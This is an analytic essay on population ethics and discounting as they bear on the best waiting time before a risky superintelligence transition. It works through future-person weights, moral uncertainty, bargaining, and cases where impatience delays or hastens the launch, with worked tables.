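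A defender can reply that no such device existed, so the view would not have led earlier generations to ruin. A defender can also accept the conclusion, since people who never exist cannot complain. But most people alive now are glad that their ancestors did not get to make that choice selfishly, and it is hard to see why people born after 2100 should matter less to us than we should have mattered to people in 1300. The example shows how much someone has to give up to hold the view without qualification, but it does not refute the view.

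Another objection builds on Bostrom's point that p can also stand for the share of people who die. On the existing-people view, a 19% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 19% of people, or about one and a half billion today. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill that many so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the survivors of the plan could have descendants and rebuild, while losing the gamble would leave nobody alive. So anyone with that concern who finds the plan unacceptable should reject the gamble too.

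Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same, and that the plan would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which many egalitarians would object to. The distinction between killing and allowing is a good reason to find the plan especially repugnant, but it does less to excuse a government or company that launches the system itself. The point about equality is odder, since people are equal after a failed gamble only because everyone is dead. Still, the objection depends on its premise that future generations matter at least a little. Without it, the two cases are equal in expected years of life, and someone who rejects the plan has to appeal to rights or fairness instead.

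Bostrom defended studying this view by arguing that governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on amenities for the present population than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave later generations with large debts. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, and said that he probably doesn't either. But he pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct as long as everyone now alive can live happily to the end of their life.

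## Giving future people less weight than existing people

Most people probably care about future people, but less than about people now alive. The common model represents this by giving future people a weight w between 0 and 1. Someone who sets w at one half would rather save one person alive today than one person in 2200, but would save three people in 2200 over one today. An intermediate weight rarely produces a date between the dates for w = 0 and w = 1, even though it seems like a natural compromise.

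### A step down or a slope

The weight can be lower for all future people alike, or it can keep falling the later they live. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, allowed for both when they modelled how much a nation saves. In slightly different notation, each generation tries to maximise

own welfare + w(λ · next generation's welfare + λ² · the following generation's welfare + …)

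Here w multiplies the weight of every generation after the present one equally, and λ (lambda) is the share of weight that remains after each further generation. If w is 1 and λ is below 1, weight falls by the same proportion with each generation, which is ordinary pure time preference. Phelps and Pollak called this case perfect altruism, because a generation then compares itself with the next one exactly as it compares any later generation with its successor. If w is one half and λ is 1, every later generation gets half the weight of the present one, so someone's grandchild counts exactly as much as a person born in the year 12,000.

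Giving all future people the same reduced weight (a step) would not change the best date for the transition if only future people had anything at stake, because it would reduce the value of every date by the same proportion. A step matters only when the interests of future people compete with those of people now alive. A slope, which gives people less weight the later they live, also changes the weight of future people relative to one another, and the difference compounds over time.

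The weight people give to future generations can decline more slowly than it first appears. *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) considers people who care about their descendants' overall happiness, including the happiness those descendants get from caring about their own children. Suppose a generation gives its children's overall happiness a weight of 40%, its grandchildren's 16% and its great-grandchildren's 6.4%. The grandchildren also count indirectly, because their parents care about them. Including such indirect concern, the weights on what each generation itself consumes are 40%, 32% and 26%. This is equivalent to halving the weight of every future generation once, then reducing it by 20% for each generation into the future.

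In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Arrow (1995) defended giving future people less weight on ethical grounds. He accepted that impartial morality treats all generations alike, but denied that people must always comply with it in full. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he thought people also have obligations to themselves. He concluded that each generation may favour itself, while giving at least the distant generations the same weight as one another.

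Arrow was writing about saving, where a selfish generation merely leaves less to its heirs. Launching a dangerous technology early is harder to excuse, because there might be no heirs. But waiting requires a real sacrifice from people who will die before the transition, so the permission seems relevant, though it doesn't determine how large w should be.

### Partiality towards the next generation

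Mogensen instead defends a weight that declines gradually from one generation to the next. Caney argues that a person's place in time cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower status. People may likewise care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about remote descendants.

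Parfit pointed out that a discount on the weight of future people has to level off. Mogensen tests discount rates by the rule that a descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. At 1.5% a year, one person now would count as much as 1,710 descendants 500 years from now. By that rule, anyone who accepts this should also value one relative above 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below about 1/500.

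Kinship also seems to cover too few people. A Norwegian with no relatives in Kenya has no family reason to prefer Kenyans in 2030 to Kenyans in 2130. Mogensen replies that some decisions, including those about risks from artificial intelligence, belong to humanity as a whole. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, everyone now alive may together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones. This argument would not apply to a single company or government that launched on its own, since most of the next generation would not be its own people's children.

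Parfit's objection that special relationships don't excuse grave harms is harder to answer. Mogensen replies that relationships do matter to the ethics of harm, since diverting a runaway trolley onto one's own child seems worse than diverting it onto a stranger. But this example shows only that kinship strengthens the reasons against harming someone. It gives no reason to think that the absence of kinship weakens them, which is what Parfit denied.

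Mogensen also thinks that a generation may favour itself over its descendants but would do nothing wrong by giving them equal weight.

### Uncertainty about whether future people count

A person can also arrive at an intermediate weight without believing it is correct. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, ask what people should do when unsure how to value the existence of additional people. They propose treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by multiplying the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true.

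Suppose someone gives probability c to the total view, on which everyone's welfare counts equally, and probability 1 − c to the view that only people now alive count. Living people count on both views, so they get a weight of 1, while future people count only on the total view, so they get a weight of c.

Even a small probability that the total view is true can justify a sacrifice for future people. In one of Greaves and Ord's examples, humanity would last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the rival theory opposes it, so a person should make it if they think the total view is at least about 1% as likely as its rival.

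Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction. But under the obvious alternative, acting on whichever theory seems most likely, a small difference in confidence can lead to a very different decision. In the example below, someone 51% confident that only living people count would wait nine years, and someone 49% confident would wait 39.

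### The best date when both groups count

Suppose the transition risk is 50% today and r is 0.1. People now alive lose the prize at 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's model, and humanity loses it at 0.1% a year. To keep the example simple, it ignores the value of life before the transition. Let A be what people now alive would gain from a successful transition today, and let B be what later people would gain, multiplied by w. The value of a transition at time t is then

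W(t) = (1 − p(t)) · (A · e^(−0.025t) + B · e^(−0.001t))

Delay wears away the two parts at different speeds. The combined rate of loss, h(t), is an average of 2.5% and 0.1%, weighted by how much each group still has at stake:

h(t) = (0.025 · A · e^(−0.025t) + 0.001 · B · e^(−0.001t)) / (A · e^(−0.025t) + B · e^(−0.001t))

The best date is when the transition risk has fallen to h(t) / (h(t) + r).

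The wait is 9.2 years if only people now alive count, 39.2 years if only the future counts, and 16.5 years if the two stakes are equal. In the equal case, h starts at 1.3% and falls as today's people die, because their stake disappears faster and so becomes a smaller share of the total. After 16.5 years, about a third of them have died and h is just under 1.1%. The wait ends then because the threshold is 9.6%, equal to the transition risk.

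### How small the weight has to be

The stakes for existing and future people are equal when the weight on each future person, w, is about one in a million. Eight billion existing people who each gained 1,400 years would gain 11.2 trillion years of life in total. A future population of ten billion that lasted for a billion years would have ten billion billion years of life.

| Future weight w | Future stake ÷ present stake | Best wait | Transition risk at that date |
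|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.2 years | 20% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.09 | 10.0 years | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 0.9 | 15.9 years | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 31.5 years | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 38.2 years | 1.1% |
| 1% | 8,900 | 39.2 years | 1.0% |
| 1 | 890,000 | 39.2 years | 1.0% |

Nearly all the compromise dates come from weights between one in ten million and one in ten thousand. Cutting the weight on future people from 100% to 1% brings the transition forward by about four days. Even if every future person got only Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500, the transition would come less than three weeks earlier.

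Few people who think of themselves as moderates would accept the weights in the middle of the table. If a future person counts one millionth as much as a living person, it is better to save two people alive today than a million people in the next century. Someone who finds that appalling, but still thinks living people should count ten times as much as future people, has almost as strong a reason to wait as someone who weights everyone equally.

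The middle ground is wider if the future is short. If humanity lasts only 10,000 years after the transition, the stakes are equal at a weight of about 11%, which a reasonable person might well hold. But this applies only to someone who is very sure that the future is short. A 1% chance of a billion years adds ten million years to the expected length of the future, and this alone lowers the weight for equal stakes to about one in 9,000.

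### Ways to restore a compromise

One way to keep an enormous future from dominating is to put a ceiling on its value. Greaves and Ord discuss "variable value" views, on which each additional person adds less to the value of the world as the population grows. If the ceiling made the whole future worth no more than the present stake, the wait would be at most 16.5 years, however long humanity lasted. But the value of a new life would then depend on how many other people had ever lived. If archaeologists discovered that ancient populations were much larger than previously thought, each life begun next century would add slightly less value. The ceiling also has little effect for someone who is unsure about it. Anyone who gives even a one-in-a-thousand chance to the total view, and follows Greaves and Ord's method, would still wait about 39 years.

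Another approach is to give each moral view equal influence, regardless of how high the stakes are on that view. One version rescales the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. Greaves and Ord note that this makes it harder for one view to dominate another, but the result can depend on which options are included. In the example, if the two views are equally likely and the options are to launch on any date or never, the best wait is 14.5 years. Removing "never" and every date more than 20 years away reduces the best wait to 12 years, even though the society was not going to choose any of the removed options.

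Another approach, suggested by the "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentions, is bargaining between one delegation for people now alive and another for future people. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the date that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If no agreement means no transition, two equally powerful delegations settle on a wait of 14.7 years. If it means an immediate launch, they settle on about 12. If the future delegation has a tenth of the bargaining power and the fallback is no transition, the wait is ten years. Multiplying values by probabilities, with the same 10% on the future's side, would give almost the full 39 years.

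Bargaining therefore prevents a theory that people consider unlikely from dictating their decision, but it takes no account of how much is at stake. The two delegations would agree on the same date whether the transition gave people now alive another 1,400 years or only 14, and whether the future lasted a thousand years or a billion. This may be a fair way to settle a dispute between citizens, but it is a strange method for one person who is unsure, since she presumably wants to know which mistake would be worse.

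A slope also restores a compromise. Suppose that future people start with full weight, that their weight then falls each year, and that the long lives of people now alive still count in full:

| Yearly fall in future people's weight | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 years |
| 0.01% | 31.0 years |
| 0.1% | 15.3 years |
| 1% | 9.6 years |

At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, an endless future of ten billion people counts for about ten trillion years of life, close to the 11.2 trillion at stake for the living. This rate may be the most natural compromise, because it gives nearly full weight to everyone's grandchildren. But it is open to Parfit's objection to compounding, since a life 10,000 years from now would count for one 22,000th of a life today. Adding Mogensen's floor of 1/500 would meet that objection, but even this minimum weight adds up to so much over a billion years that the future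 would far outweigh the living.

### When later generations decide again

Phelps and Pollak saw that generations will disagree about the same plan if each gives all later generations equal weight, but less than its own. The committee that awarded Phelps his Nobel Prize (2006) used a family as an example. Suppose you care equally about your child and your grandchild, but more about yourself, and your child feels the same way about the generations after her. You will want your child to save more for your grandchild than she will choose to. Each generation therefore decides how much to save expecting its heirs to be more selfish than it would like.

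The result can be bad for everyone. The earlier weights had a step down to one half and a slope of 20% per generation. With those weights, if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption and savings earn a fixed return, each generation passes on two thirds of its wealth. Yet every generation would be better off, by its own standards, if all had to pass on 77%. Each would dislike its own extra saving but gain more from the others' extra saving. The committee noted that economists have used this argument to justify public pension systems.

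The timing problem produces a similar disagreement. In the example with equal stakes, a planner today wants to wait 16.5 years, because by then many of today's people will have died and the future will make up more of the remaining stakes. But people born in the meantime, whom the planner gave less weight as future people, will give themselves full weight. If whoever is alive keeps reconsidering the decision and always gives the living and the future equal stakes, h stays at 1.3% and they launch after 14.7 years, at a risk of 11.5% instead of 9.6%.

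Today's planner might therefore want a treaty that forbids a launch until the risk is below 10%. Unlike forced saving, this would not benefit everyone. Each generation can save more in return for later generations doing the same, but the transition happens only once, so the people who have to wait the extra two years get nothing in return. The dispute is also fairly small, since the earlier launch loses only about 0.2% of the expected value by the planner's own standards.

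Arrow showed that, on certain assumptions about welfare, generations who each favour themselves end up saving as if they all discounted the future at one constant rate. He excluded irreversible decisions, but the same thing happens in the launch example. A single planner with a constant pure time preference of 1.2% a year would also launch after 14.7 years, even though nobody in the example has that preference. Arrow concluded that self-regard gives pure time preference a foundation. His result helps to predict what self-interested generations will do, but it is weak evidence of what they should do, since in the saving example they would all prefer a different outcome.

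The disagreement would be irrational in one person, who would keep abandoning her own plans. Mogensen argues that a society is different, because its later members are different people with different loyalties, and nobody expects two people to have the same preferences. This seems right, but it doesn't tell the planner whether to try to bind those later members. The Nash bargain avoids the conflict if the transition can't happen without an agreement. Each new pair of delegations then settles on the same threshold of 11.5%, so nobody has a reason to reopen the agreement.

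### People born during the wait

The planner's calculation treats a child who will be born next month as a future person. If w is one in a million, she counts for a millionth as much as her older sister today, but the two will count equally once she is born. It is hard to believe that birth makes so much difference to how much her interests should count in a decision made today.

Greaves and Ord describe a view on which people count only if they will exist whichever option someone chooses. A baby already on the way would count, but many people born years later would not, because a decision about superintelligence would affect where people live and when they have children, and so which children they have.

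Another possibility is to give full weight to everyone who is alive when the transition happens. In a population of constant size, births then make up for deaths, so unless humanity goes extinct, delay doesn't reduce the number of people who benefit. The best wait is 39.2 years, even if people born after the transition get no weight. But this approach assumes that somebody else's birth fully makes up for the death of an old woman who just misses the transition, and people who hold the existing-people view deny that.

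Someone could also give people born during the wait half the weight of people alive today, and give no weight to anyone born after the transition. If each person born during the wait would gain as much from the transition as a person alive today, the best wait is again 16.5 years. A weight of 10% gives 10.2 years, and a weight of 90% gives 31.5. Ordinary weights produce a compromise because the people born during the wait number in the billions, like the people alive today, and not in the billions of billions. The drawback is that this approach ignores everyone born after the transition, including the later children of people now alive.

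## When discounting brings the date forward and when it pushes it back

A higher pure time preference (δ) has two opposing effects on the best date for the transition, so it can move the date either way. In the earlier examples about humanity, a δ of 3% brought the date forward by more than 30 years. But when Bostrom adds the same 3% to his model of people now alive, and assumes that superintelligence would make their lives longer but no better, the best date moves later. If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

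The usual view that impatience shortens a wait comes from cases in which the size of the reward doesn't depend on how impatient the person is. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting in economics, biology and machine learning, and derives a single rule for all of them, which is to wait while the reward's growth rate is above the discount rate and to act when the two are equal. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year, the best wait is 1 divided by the discount rate, which is 20 years at 5% and 10 years at 10%. In such cases impatience doesn't reduce the reward's value on the day it is collected, just as a £1,000 cheque is worth £1,000 to anyone who cashes it. But the reward in the timing problem consists of years of life after the transition, some of them centuries after, so an impatient person values it less even at the moment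 of winning it.

### The delay effect and the prize effect

With a higher δ, each year of waiting reduces the value of whatever the society hopes to gain by a larger share. This delay effect favours an earlier date. The prize effect favours a later one, because discounting reduces the value of a very long life more than that of an ordinary one, so the prize shrinks relative to the life people risk to get it.

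At a δ of 3%, the 40 years that Bostrom expects people to live without the transition are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years he expects them to live after a successful one are worth about 33. Success would then be less than twice as valuable as life without the transition, and few people would take a large risk for that gain.

The threshold is the highest risk worth taking if the choice were now or never, multiplied by the share of that risk still worth taking when the society can wait, which is (m + δ)/(m + δ + r). The prize effect lowers the first number, and the delay effect raises the second.

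| Life after a success | δ | Highest risk, now or never | Share still worth taking | Risk threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 0 | 97% | 19% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| As good as now | 3% | 44% | 34% | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| Ten times as good | 0 | 99.7% | 19% | 19.1% | 9.1 years |
| Ten times as good | 3% | 94% | 34% | 32.4% | 4.1 years |

The delay effect is the same size in both cases. The prize effect more than halves the now-or-never figure when life only gets longer, but hardly changes it when life gets ten times better, because discounting can't remove an improvement that begins straight away.

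A discount rate that Bostrom calls "medium" lowers the most startling number in his paper from 97% to 44%. In his table for that rate, people should never launch if the risk is 50% and safety never improves.

### Where the direction changes

Bostrom notes that discounting speeds up the launch when the gain in quality is "sufficiently large", without saying how large that is. His formula for the threshold contains the answer. Putting V = q₁/(m₁ + δ) into the threshold gives

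p* = [(m + δ) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + δ)] / (m + δ + r)

which is the same as

p* = (1 − q₀/q₁) + [(m − m₁)(q₀/q₁) − r(1 − q₀/q₁)] / (m + δ + r)

In this form δ appears only once, at the bottom of the last fraction. Raising δ makes that fraction smaller in size, so the threshold moves closer to 1 − q₀/q₁. If the top of the fraction is negative, the threshold was below that level and rises towards it, which brings the date forward. The top is negative exactly when

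q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m − m₁)/r

If the improvement in quality is smaller than this, a higher δ pushes the date back. If the two sides are equal, δ has no effect on the date. The condition does not contain δ, so raising δ from 4% to 5% moves the date in the same direction as raising it from zero to 1%, though usually by less.

Someone so impatient that only the next moment mattered would accept any risk p below 1 − q₀/q₁. Below that level, the quality of life after a success multiplied by the chance of success, (1 − p)q₁, is greater than the quality of life now, q₀. Whether discounting brings the best date forward or pushes it back therefore depends on whether a transition at that date would immediately raise people's expected quality of life.

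If the transition raises expected welfare right away, impatient people want it sooner, as the usual view predicts. If it doesn't, the transition is an investment, which impatient people are slower to make. Suppose the transition would make life longer but no better, and carries a 19% risk of killing everyone. It then cuts expected welfare in the following year by about 19%, because survivors live much as before. The gain comes decades later, when people who would have died of old age are still alive. Tannira and Bettencourt find that discounting encourages people to put off a loss unless the loss is growing fast enough, and it has a similar effect when an expected loss is followed by a distant gain.

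### How much better life has to become

With m at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and transition risk falling by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the critical ratio is about 1.23. Discounting therefore brings the best date forward only if life after the transition is more than about 23% better than life before it. The table gives the best wait in years when the risk starts at 50%.

| Life after a success | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
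|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 1.23 times as good | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Better without limit | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Quality of life matters much more to people who discount the future than to people with no time preference, who hardly care about it because a life 35 times as long already outweighs everything else. At a discount rate of 5%, the difference between a life that is no better and one that is ten times better changes the best waiting time by about ten years.

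In the last row, the threshold reaches its maximum of (m + δ)/(m + δ + r), which is 34% when δ is 3%. Bostrom remarks that making life 1,000 or 10,000 times better would make little difference compared with more modest improvements. At a δ of 3%, going from ten times better to infinitely better shortens the wait by only about six months. However good life would be afterwards, an immediate launch at a 50% risk is justified only if m + δ is at least as large as r. Here that requires a pure time preference of 8% a year, well above what most economists would defend.

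Slower safety progress raises the critical ratio. If transition risk falls by only 1% a year, the ratio is about 3.4. These are the waits, in years, from a starting risk of 80%:

| Life after a success | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 14.3 | 49.7 | 75.8 | 102.5 |
| Twice as good | 12.9 | 21.9 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Ten times as good | 11.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 | None |

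When progress is this slow, discounting pushes the launch date back if the transition would only double quality of life. People with no time preference should launch at a risk of about 70%, but a 30% chance of a life twice as good is worse than the present for anyone who looks only at the next few years. Roughly a tenfold improvement is needed to make the gamble worthwhile in the short term. With that improvement, a δ of 3% cuts the wait from almost 12 years to less than three months.

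The longest waits in this table are best read as decisions not to make the transition at all. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only 15% of the people now alive would live to benefit from a transition 76 years away.

Bostrom also has a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. In this version, no simple condition determines which way discounting moves the date, but it can still move it either way. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a δ of 3% lengthens the wait from 11.7 years to 12.6 if life is no better after the transition, and shortens it from about 11.5 years to 8.4 if life is twice as good. Discounting delays the date less in this version because it narrows the gap between a long life and a short one, so diminishing returns have less effect.

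### Which impatient people should hurry

Bostrom writes that, other things equal, people with higher discount rates should prefer an earlier launch, as should the old, the sick and the poor. The claim about discount rates holds only above the critical ratio. Below it, a higher rate can lengthen the wait. In his own tables, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% adds almost ten years when safety progress is slow and quality doubles.

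Whether a 23% improvement is hard to reach depends on what it consists of. If η is 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's welfare by only a sixth on Jones's figures, which is less than 23%. An impatient American who expected superintelligence to bring only money and longer life should therefore wait slightly longer than a patient one (9.8 years if δ is 3%, compared with 9.3 years if δ is zero). If η is 1, consumption would have to grow about fourfold to reach the critical ratio, which is a modest forecast by the standards of this literature.

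Poorer people have much more to gain. On the same assumptions with η at 2, someone living on a fifth of average American consumption could end up 3.5 times as well off, so impatience would be a strong reason for them to want the transition sooner. A rich person and a poor person with the same discount rate and the same view of the risks could therefore respond to their impatience in opposite ways. Most of what Bostrom hopes for, such as freedom from pain and restored youth, is not consumption in the ordinary sense, so even a rich person might expect to gain well over 23%.

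The critical ratio also depends on how soon someone is likely to die. For a person with a 10% chance of dying each year it is 1.94, because longer life is a much larger part of what they stand to gain. For a healthy 20-year-old whose death rate would not change, it is 1, so discounting brings her best date forward if she expects any improvement at all.

The same would be true of everyone if ordinary medicine cured ageing first. Suppose death rates had already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year, and a successful transition would still make life twice as good. If the risk starts at 50%, people with no time preference should wait about 47 years. With a δ of 1.5% they should wait 19 years, and with 3%, 14 years. If people had stopped dying altogether, the date would depend almost entirely on their impatience. Bostrom points out that they might still want to launch without an extremely long delay, provided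 that life would improve and they discounted the future.

### Humanity as a whole

For humanity, with m at 0.1%, r at 0.1 and no danger after a success, the critical ratio is 1.01. Impatience therefore favours an earlier date even if the transition makes the world only 1% better, which is why discounting brought the date forward, as expected, in nearly all the earlier calculations about humanity.

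If we add up everyone's welfare, a larger population has the same effect as better lives. If ten billion people live after the transition instead of eight billion, and each is as well off as people are now, q₁/q₀ is 1.25. The larger population does not raise the ratio on the existing-people view, which does not count the extra two billion.

Impatience delays a transition only if the transition brings almost nothing except safety. With a starting risk of 50%, a society that expected only safety should wait 39 years with no time preference and 42 years at a δ of 3%. If the transition also made life 10% better, the wait at a δ of 3% would fall to 29 years. So in practice the prize effect matters mainly to people who care about their own survival or that of their contemporaries.

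Discounting can also make a society accept a transition that a patient society would refuse forever. In the earlier case where success doubled both the quality of life and the yearly chance of extinction, no risk was worth taking without time preference. At a δ of 1%, the risk threshold is 4.5%, and a society that starts with a 20% risk should go ahead after 15 years. Anyone who finds it outrageous to trade many later lives for a few present ones will find this trade a particularly clear example, since the transition halves humanity's expected future even when it succeeds.

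### When value keeps growing

The condition assumes that life after a successful transition stays equally good. If its value instead grows at a yearly rate g, through a rising population or better lives, the prize becomes

V = q₁ / (m₁ + δ − g)

and a small change in δ can change it enormously. Suppose that growth is 2% a year and a success removes the danger of extinction. The prize is worth 1,000 years of initial welfare at a δ of 2.1%, but only 100 years at 3%. If δ is 2% or less and the growth never stops, the prize has no limit.

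Population growth has a different effect if it depends on the transition. Steady population growth offsets part of the discount rate, as in Jones's model. If the population would grow just as fast without the transition, the only effect is that the society behaves as if it were more patient. The critical ratio stays the same because it does not depend on δ.

Growth that begins only after a success puts more of the prize into the distant future, where discounting does the most damage. It raises the critical ratio to 1 + (m − m₁ + g)/r, although this applies only once δ is high enough to keep the prize finite. For humanity, with growth of 2%, the ratio rises from 1.01 to 1.21. If life is no better on the day of the transition but improves by 2% a year from then on, the best date moves in both directions as δ rises:

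| δ | Risk threshold | Best wait from a risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 39 years |
| 1% | 9.9% | 16 years |
| 2% | 17.4% | 10.6 years |
| 3% | 16.0% | 11.4 years |
| 5% | 13.9% | 12.8 years |

At discount rates up to 2%, the prize is unlimited and only the delay effect operates, so the threshold is at its maximum. Above 2%, the prize is finite and the prize effect dominates. This reversal is gradual, since the tenfold fall in the prize between 2.1% and 3% adds less than a year to the wait.

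Economists know a similar pattern from business investment. Chetty (2007), in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*, studied how firms time irreversible investments with uncertain returns. A higher interest rate discourages investment by making capital more expensive, but it also raises the cost of waiting for information. At low rates the second effect is larger, so firms invest more when the rate goes up. The parallel is loose, since Chetty's firms wait in order to learn and the society in the common model waits for the risk to fall. But it suggests that economists who expect a higher rate always to discourage a long-term project are making the same kind of mistake as people who expect impatience always to hurry one.

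### Short horizons as an argument for speed

Arguments for faster AI development often give less weight to the far future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends acceleration because it would bring billions of people alive today faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He sets the far future aside because he thinks nobody can forecast it, not because of pure time preference.

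Setting aside remote generations favours an earlier date, because it removes the main reason to wait several decades. But if nobody can foresee the distant future, the centuries of extra life that people now alive might gain are just as uncertain. Suppose someone counts only what happens to existing people in the next 50 years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the transition only lengthens life, their best wait is 11.1 years, compared with 9.4 years when all 1,400 years count. If it also makes life twice as good, the short horizon instead cuts the best wait from 9.2 years to 7.1. Prosperity therefore gives someone with a short horizon a stronger reason to hurry than a cure for ageing does.

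Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. If he is right, r is close to zero and the critical ratio is enormous, so hardly any improvement in life would be large enough for impatience to bring the best date forward. The choice is then nearly now or never, and discounting only lowers the highest risk worth taking. At a δ of 3%, that risk is 44% if life gets longer but no better, and 72% if it also becomes twice as good. Barnett can still favour acceleration, because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Someone who shared his doubts about delay but put the chance of extinction at 50% could reject the transition altogether because of their short horizon.

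## Whether equal weight demands endless waiting

An impatient society will eventually make the transition or reject it, but a society that gives every generation equal weight may wait forever, because there may always be something to gain from waiting another year. Critics also argue that, even if the wait ends, equal weighting places too heavy a burden on the people who live and die during it.

The problem of endless waiting arises when only the transition threatens humanity, the future never ends and transition risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and r is 0.1. If the society waits a little longer, it loses a little of the better life that would follow a success, but it improves its chance of getting the rest. The table shows how long the future has to last for the extra wait to be worthwhile, if life after the transition is vastly better than life now.

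| Wait so far | Remaining transition risk | Length of future that justifies waiting a little longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 44 years |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 3,000 years |
| 100 years | 1 in 44,000 | 440,000 years |
| 150 years | 1 in 6.5 million | 65 million years |
| 200 years | 1 in 970 million | 9.7 billion years |

An endless future is longer than any figure in the last column, so postponing the launch again is always better than going ahead. But a society that always postpones never makes the transition, which is worse than launching today.

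Economists face the same problem with saving. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine someone who doesn't care when she consumes and whose investments always grow. She would keep investing and "grow fabulously rich while living in abject poverty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example from David Gale, in which infinitely many generations share a cake that never spoils. Each extra bite is worth less than the one before, so equal slices are better than unequal ones. But the only equal division gives everyone nothing, which is the worst division.

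### Ranking futures that never end

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that any ranking of endless futures that meets a few mild conditions must show some impatience. One condition, sensitivity, is that a future is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Another, continuity, is that very small changes to a future should not make it much better or worse. Arrow called this result "a crushing answer" to people who want to treat all generations alike.

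An example shows why these conditions conflict with equal treatment. Suppose one generation has a feast and all the others live exactly alike. If all generations count equally, a feast next century is as good as a feast in a million years or a billion. But the longer people postpone the feast, the longer their history is identical to one with no feast. Continuity then implies that having no feast is just as good as having one, while sensitivity implies that it is worse. Anyone who accepts both conditions therefore has to care when the feast happens.

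In the example, two futures count as close if they match for long enough. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) also considered a stricter definition, under which two futures are close only if no generation's welfare differs much between them. Under that definition, postponing the feast does not bring the plan closer to one without a feast. Equal treatment still conflicts with the other two conditions, though the proof is harder.

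Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no rule for scoring futures with numbers, even a discontinuous one, can always give a higher score when someone gains and nobody loses, and also give the same score when two generations swap places. Rankings without scores can meet both conditions, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly.

Basu and Mitra explain in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably* that scores become possible again if they have to meet weaker requirements. For example, if welfare comes in whole steps and the score has to rise only when every generation gains, a society can score each future by its worst-off generation. But this score would be a poor guide to timing. The generations that wait will be worse off than those that come after a success, so a transition after any delay would not raise the score.

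These theorems are less damaging to equal weighting than Arrow's phrase suggests. Koopmans began with the choices of an individual consumer, and Arrow quotes Koopmans's "ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, report that Diamond later argued against using such results to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

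A society choosing a date also doesn't need to rank every imaginable future. It can use the overtaking criterion, on which one plan beats another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. As the HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* explains, this criterion can leave some plans unranked, so a plan that nothing beats may still not beat every other plan. But it does rank the dates in the table, placing every later date above every earlier one.

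Equal weighting can compare the dates, but none is best because a later date is always better. Someone offered any whole number of pounds would have the same difficulty, which would be no reason for her to value money less. She should name a very large number. The society can likewise choose a date that is nearly as good as any other. After 62 years the chance of success is 99.9%, so waiting longer can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that even so small an increase in the chance of an infinite future is infinitely valuable, but that view would make almost any decision difficult.

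### Why Bliss does not help

Ramsey's method is to minimise the total shortfall from Bliss, the highest attainable rate of enjoyment. This works for saving because a nation can keep getting closer to Bliss, and if it closes the gap fast enough, its total shortfall over all time is finite. A plan that stays a fixed distance below Bliss has an infinite shortfall, so Ramsey thought that approaching Bliss was "infinitely more desirable than any other course of action".

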